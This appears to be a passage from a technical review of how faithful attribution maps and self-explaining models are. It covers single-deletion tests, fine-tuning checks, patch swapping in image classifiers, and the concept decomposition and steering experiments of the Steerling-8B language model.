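Let c_j(x) be the contribution of square j to the score of image x, and let x′ be the image with square m blanked. In any network with an exact sum, both images' scores are sums of contributions, so the drop in the score is

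c_m(x) − c_m(x′) + Σ_{j≠m} ( c_j(x) − c_j(x′) )

The map shows only the first term. The second term is what the blank contributes, and the sum is the total change in the other squares' contributions. In a BagNet, blanking a square can affect only the patches that overlap it, so more distant squares add nothing to this sum. In a B-cos network, the blank can change the cosine factors throughout the network, and therefore the weights on all 15 other squares. If these changes are large, the deletion effects may not have the same order as the contributions.

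The ablation by Tomczyk and colleagues supports this explanation, since encoding bird parts in isolation raised the correlation between contributions and deletion effects. When they fine-tuned the network with each part still isolated, the correlation reached 0.90 and accuracy was 91.9%. Fine-tuning it with parts that could exchange information through attention gave slightly higher accuracy, 92.6%, but lowered the correlation to 0.31.

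Their comparison of different models shows that the correlation is affected by more than how much contributions depend on other parts. PDiscoFormer, a transformer that classifies images by automatically discovered parts, had the highest correlation of the competing models, at 0.34, yet erasing everything except one part changed 43% of the evidence it credited to parts. For ProtoViT, which compares parts with learned examples, erasing changed only 10% of that evidence, but the correlation was 0.11. Sum-of-Parts had a correlation of only 0.04, even though it encodes its groups separately.

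The B-cos network may also have adapted less well to blank patches. Even after fine-tuning, blanking the worst patch lowered its accuracy by 38 percentage points, compared with 23 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 13 for BagNet. Some of its deletion effects could therefore still come from the blank itself. Contributions can also be predictive when a network does not process patches separately. The Shapley-trained networks of Fan and colleagues exchange information between patches, but they matched BagNet on a related test because they were trained to produce contributions that predict the scores of partial images.

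### Does the test favour independent patches?

One could object that single deletion rewards networks for processing patches independently, which is a property of the network, not a merit of its explanation. Hesse and colleagues accept that the test rests on a simplification. They reply that the network is already the exact account of its behaviour but is too complex to understand, so an explanation has to be a simpler approximation. Single deletion assumes that this approximation treats each part on its own. *FunnyBirds* adds that most existing explanations give one number per part, so testing them on combinations would not yet make sense.

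The reply is reasonable for anyone who wants to use a map to predict what would happen if one patch were missing. A low score then means that the map predicts this poorly, whatever the reason. The map may still correctly show the weights that the network applied.

A high score is likely when patches contribute separately, but a network that mixes patches could have an equally predictive map. For any network, one could use the 16 deletion effects as the contributions and add the same constant to each, so that they sum to the class score. The constant doesn't change their order, so the rank correlation would be 1. For the two-pixel B-cos unit, the deletion effects are 1.8 and −1.2, and adding 0.6 to each gives 2.4 and −0.6, which are also its Shapley values.

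A more serious limitation is that deleting one patch at a time cannot detect interactions between patches. The map of the brightest-pixel classifier gets a rank correlation of 1, although neither the map nor the single deletions show that the third pixel matters once the second is gone. A map can therefore score perfectly on this test and still make large errors about the effect of deleting several patches together.

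### Whether fine-tuning changes the model

The in-domain score describes the network after fine-tuning, which might work differently from the original. Hesse and colleagues checked this for a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. On average, fine-tuning changed the probability of the correct class by 0.049 for the ResNet-50 and 0.028 for the VGG-16, while the two original networks differed from each other by 0.133. Grad-CAM maps changed by 0.047 and 0.039, while those of the two networks differed by 0.193. The images that most strongly activated a few randomly chosen units were also similar before and after fine-tuning.

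These checks make it unlikely that fine-tuning replaced the features the networks use. But two different architectures are a lenient standard, and the average change can be small even when some images change a lot. The researchers did not report the same checks for the two networks with built-in maps. BagNet's accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points, the largest change of any network in the benchmark, so it probably changed more than the others. But its contributions are separate before and after fine-tuning because its architecture keeps them separate.

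A user can avoid the question by deploying the fine-tuned network, which was about as accurate as the original in every case. The score then describes the network in use.

### Predicting interventions the model has practised

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues made familiar interventions part of the definition of a faithful explanation. Their agreement condition is

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Here Δ is the measured change in the output score after an intervention, such as deleting a word, and Δ̂ is the change predicted from the contributions alone. The designer states the tolerance ξ. The validity condition requires that training included such interventions or explicitly prepared the model for them.

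Agreement depends on the size of the change, which a rank correlation ignores. In the BagNet-like example with four patches, every contribution differs from its deletion effect by 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.1 is enough for single deletions. If the prediction also subtracts the blank's contribution, the error is zero. In the two-pixel B-cos unit, deleting the second pixel should change nothing according to the map, but it raises the output by 1.2. The tolerance would therefore have to be at least 1.2, although the unit's output is only 1.8. The in-domain score meets the validity condition for removing one patch, but it tests only a weaker form of agreement.

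The researchers built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to satisfy these conditions. It is trained to fill in tokens that have been replaced with a special mask token. Masking a token therefore produces the kind of input the model was trained on, and the mask token serves as a trained baseline. To assign contributions to the tokens of a prompt, the researchers use integrated gradients along a path from the mask token to the actual token. The points between the two ends are blends of a mask and a word, which never occur in the masking procedure, although the researchers describe the whole path as familiar to the model.

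The model also splits each output score exactly into contributions from about 33,000 named concepts, a larger number of unnamed ones and a remainder. Removing a concept's term from this sum changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution. As with the coefficients of self-explaining networks, this follows from the arithmetic and would be true even if the concept were meaningless.

Across a roughly thousandfold range of computing power, larger training runs improved all four of the paper's measures of interpretability. In the eight-billion-parameter model, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the terms. On capability benchmarks, the model came within roughly 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. None of the four measures tests whether predicted changes in the output agree with measured ones.

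A steering experiment gives more direct evidence about validity. The researchers added a concept's direction to the model's internal values and had another language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality. After the main training run, which had not included steering, the average concept rating rose from 0.033 to 1.072, but quality fell from 1.108 to 0.972. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the addition.

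The next comparison was between two short further training runs on the same data, only one of which included the intervention. The concept rating was 1.208 without the intervention in training and 1.244 with it, while the quality rating rose from 0.989 to 1.139. Training with the intervention therefore mainly improved the quality of the text. This supports the view that models respond better to interventions they were trained with, but it does not show that contributions predict the size of the response.

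### Swapping parts between photographs

In tests from November 2026, Tomczyk and colleagues compared deleting parts of an image in order of contribution with deleting them in random order, to allow for the network's reaction to missing content. Their model's order beat random order by 15.7 percentage points when they removed parts and by 16.7 points when they added parts to an empty image. The best competing model's margins were 12.0 and 10.4 points.

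To avoid blanks, they also replaced parts of an image with the same parts from an image of another class. On datasets of similar-looking classes, such as bird species, the new part's term pointed to the class it came from in 57 to 80% of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5%. The terms of the other parts changed by at most 0.044.

The other terms stay nearly constant because of the model's design, so this result mainly confirms that the code works. The change in the swapped part's term is more informative, because the design does not determine which class that term supports. The swapped images still combine parts that no real animal has together, which could affect the terms for pairs of parts even though each part looks natural by itself.
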